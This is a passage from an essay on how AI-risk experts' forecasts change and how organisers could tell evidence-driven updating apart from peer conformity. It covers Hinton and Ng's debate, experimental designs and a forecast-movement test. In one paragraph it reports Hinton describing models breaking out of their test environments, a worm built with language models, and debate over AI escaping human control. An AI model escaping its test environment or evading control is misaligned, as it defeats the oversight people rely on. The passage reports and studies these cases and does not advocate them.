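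When the same people forecast again, organisers can compare the change each person predicted in 2023 with the change that occurred. They would learn more about the whole method from this comparison than from any other result. The predicted change is P(U | the answer that came) minus the person's forecast at the time. The two changes won't match exactly, because several answers and a lot of other news will have arrived in between. But across a group, people who predicted larger changes should show larger changes. If there is no relation at all, conditional forecasts are a poor guide to what will bring experts together, and the question-selection scores based on them lose most of their value.

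Single public estimates are too imprecise to show whether an expert's view has moved. In December 2024, Hinton put the chance of human extinction within about 30 years at 10 to 20%, and in 2026 he called 10% a reasonable figure. Between those dates, AI went from struggling with hard mathematics to proving the Riemann hypothesis. His view may have stayed the same because he had already expected such progress, or he may have been giving round numbers to reporters.

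Hinton and Ng met again on 5 August 2026, when they shared a stage with the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li at a conference in Las Vegas. They still disagreed about whether AI might escape human control. Hinton called recent cases of models breaking out of their test environments "scary". He also described a computer worm that University of Toronto researchers built with language models. The worm looks for a new security flaw in each machine it reaches instead of relying on a known one. Ng accepted that the security risks were real but rejected the story that AI is becoming a separate species that could take over the world.

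Hinton and Ng also disagreed about regulation. Hinton compared it to a steering wheel for AI development and said companies would like people to think of it as the brakes. Ng suspected the same companies of spreading alarm to win laws against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Both therefore distrust what AI companies tell lawmakers, but they draw opposite conclusions from it. On jobs, Hinton expected AI to replace people in routine intellectual work, as mechanical diggers did in ditch-digging. Ng replied with a survey in which 1.4% of people who had lost their jobs had been replaced by AI. All three speakers agreed that education is important, according to The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology’s risk to jobs*.

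One of these disagreements is close to being a usable question. Hinton expected AI to be better than people at everything within "the next few to 20 years", and probably sooner. Ng said that people have an enormous amount of context from decades of conversations and close knowledge of their own businesses, and that he saw no plausible way for AI to match this for many decades. These predictions conflict, and a test of them could begin next year. Researchers could give an AI system access to a company's records and meetings for twelve months, and have the company's managers compare its advice on real decisions with an experienced employee's, without knowing which was which. If the test were repeated each year, Hinton should expect the AI to catch up within a few rounds, and Ng should expect it to stay well behind. Before it began, both men would have to say whether the result would change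 their estimates of the risk of extinction.

### Evidence or peer influence?

If the gap narrows, the experts may have learned something, or they may have shifted because their colleagues did. These explanations are hard to tell apart because a colleague's change of mind is itself evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues distinguish informational influence, where people treat a peer's new view as evidence, from normative influence, where they want to fit in. They left separating the two to later studies.

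The effect could be large in both cases. The median sceptic would put the risk at 1% if the median superforecaster's estimate rose to 5% or more, and at 0.02% otherwise. The concerned group's median forecast would be 6% if three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, and 32% otherwise.

This creates a risk of counting one piece of evidence many times. Suppose five forecasters each put a catastrophe at 1% and all see the same test result, which should double their odds. Each should then move to about 2%. But if each also treats the other four forecasters' changes as new, independent evidence, the odds double five times in total and everyone ends up at 24%, even though nobody wanted to fit in and every step seemed reasonable.

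Experiments on simpler questions show that people who see each other's answers can converge without becoming more accurate. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students to estimate facts, such as the length of a border, five times each. Those who could see other people's estimates moved closer together and grew more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that the average estimate did improve when each person saw only a few others' answers and nobody was at the centre of the network, because people who were badly wrong moved furthest. When one very influential person was at the centre, the group tended to follow that person, whether or not they were right. Research on AI risk has several such people, including Hinton.

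Organisers can ask each expert for three forecasts: a private one before the test result is shared, a second private one after seeing the result, and a third after seeing the other experts' forecasts. The change from the first to the second is the effect of the result, and the change from the second to the third is the effect of peers. This takes almost no extra work, but it works only if the experts don't talk to each other or read the news between forecasts.

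The conditional forecasts can also help organisers check whether experts moved because of the evidence or because of the group. Suppose two experts, Eva and Finn, both start at 20%. Before a test of AI monitors, Eva says a good result would lower her forecast to 14%, and Finn says it would lower his to 19%. The result is good, and both see that their group's median has fallen to 15%. If Eva moves to 14% and Finn to 19%, they have responded to the evidence as they said they would. If both move to 15%, the group's influence is the better explanation. If Finn moves to 14% and gives a reason he hadn't thought of before the test, he may have learned more than he expected to, so organisers should read the reasons before they accuse anyone of conformity.

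An experiment can separate the two influences. Organisers would first show the result to a small advance group and record its new forecasts. They would then randomly divide the remaining experts into four groups before publishing anything. The numbers here are invented, and every group starts with an average forecast of 20%.

| Average forecast afterwards | Not shown the advance group's forecasts | Shown the advance group's forecasts |
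|---|---|---|
| **Not told the result** | 20% | 18% |
| **Told the result** | 16% | 15.5% |

The result alone lowers the average by four points. Seeing the advance group's forecasts lowers it by two points among people who don't know the result, but by only half a point among those who do. Informational influence should produce this pattern, because colleagues' reactions add little once people have the evidence. If the last figure were 13%, colleagues' forecasts would be influencing even people who already had the evidence, and conformity would be the likelier explanation, unless those forecasts also reflected some expertise in reading the result. The 2023 study was much too small for this design. If individual changes typically vary by about five points, each cell needs around 25 people to detect a four-point difference reliably, so the study would need at least 100 experts who are willing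 to keep quiet for a week.

A standing panel allows one more check, which needs no secrecy. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin proved in 2021 that for people who update correctly, the total movement in their forecasts must equal, on average, the uncertainty they get rid of:

average of Σ(*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ)² = average of [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) − *p*ₙ(1 − *p*ₙ)]

Here *p*₀ is the first forecast, *p*ₙ is the last, and the left side is the sum of the squared changes from each forecast to the next. Someone who goes from 10% to 20%, back to 10%, up to 20% and back to 10% again has a total movement of 4 × 0.01, or 0.04. Their uncertainty is 0.09 at both the start and the end, so it has not fallen. This can happen to one person by bad luck, if real evidence happens to arrive on alternate sides. If it happens to a whole panel year after year, its members are reacting to something other than evidence, such as each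 other or the week's headlines. Rounding exaggerates the movement, since a person who hesitates between 12% and 13% may report 10% one month and 15% the next. The panel should therefore ask for exact figures. It should also ask a few people twice in the same week to measure how much their answers vary when nothing has happened.
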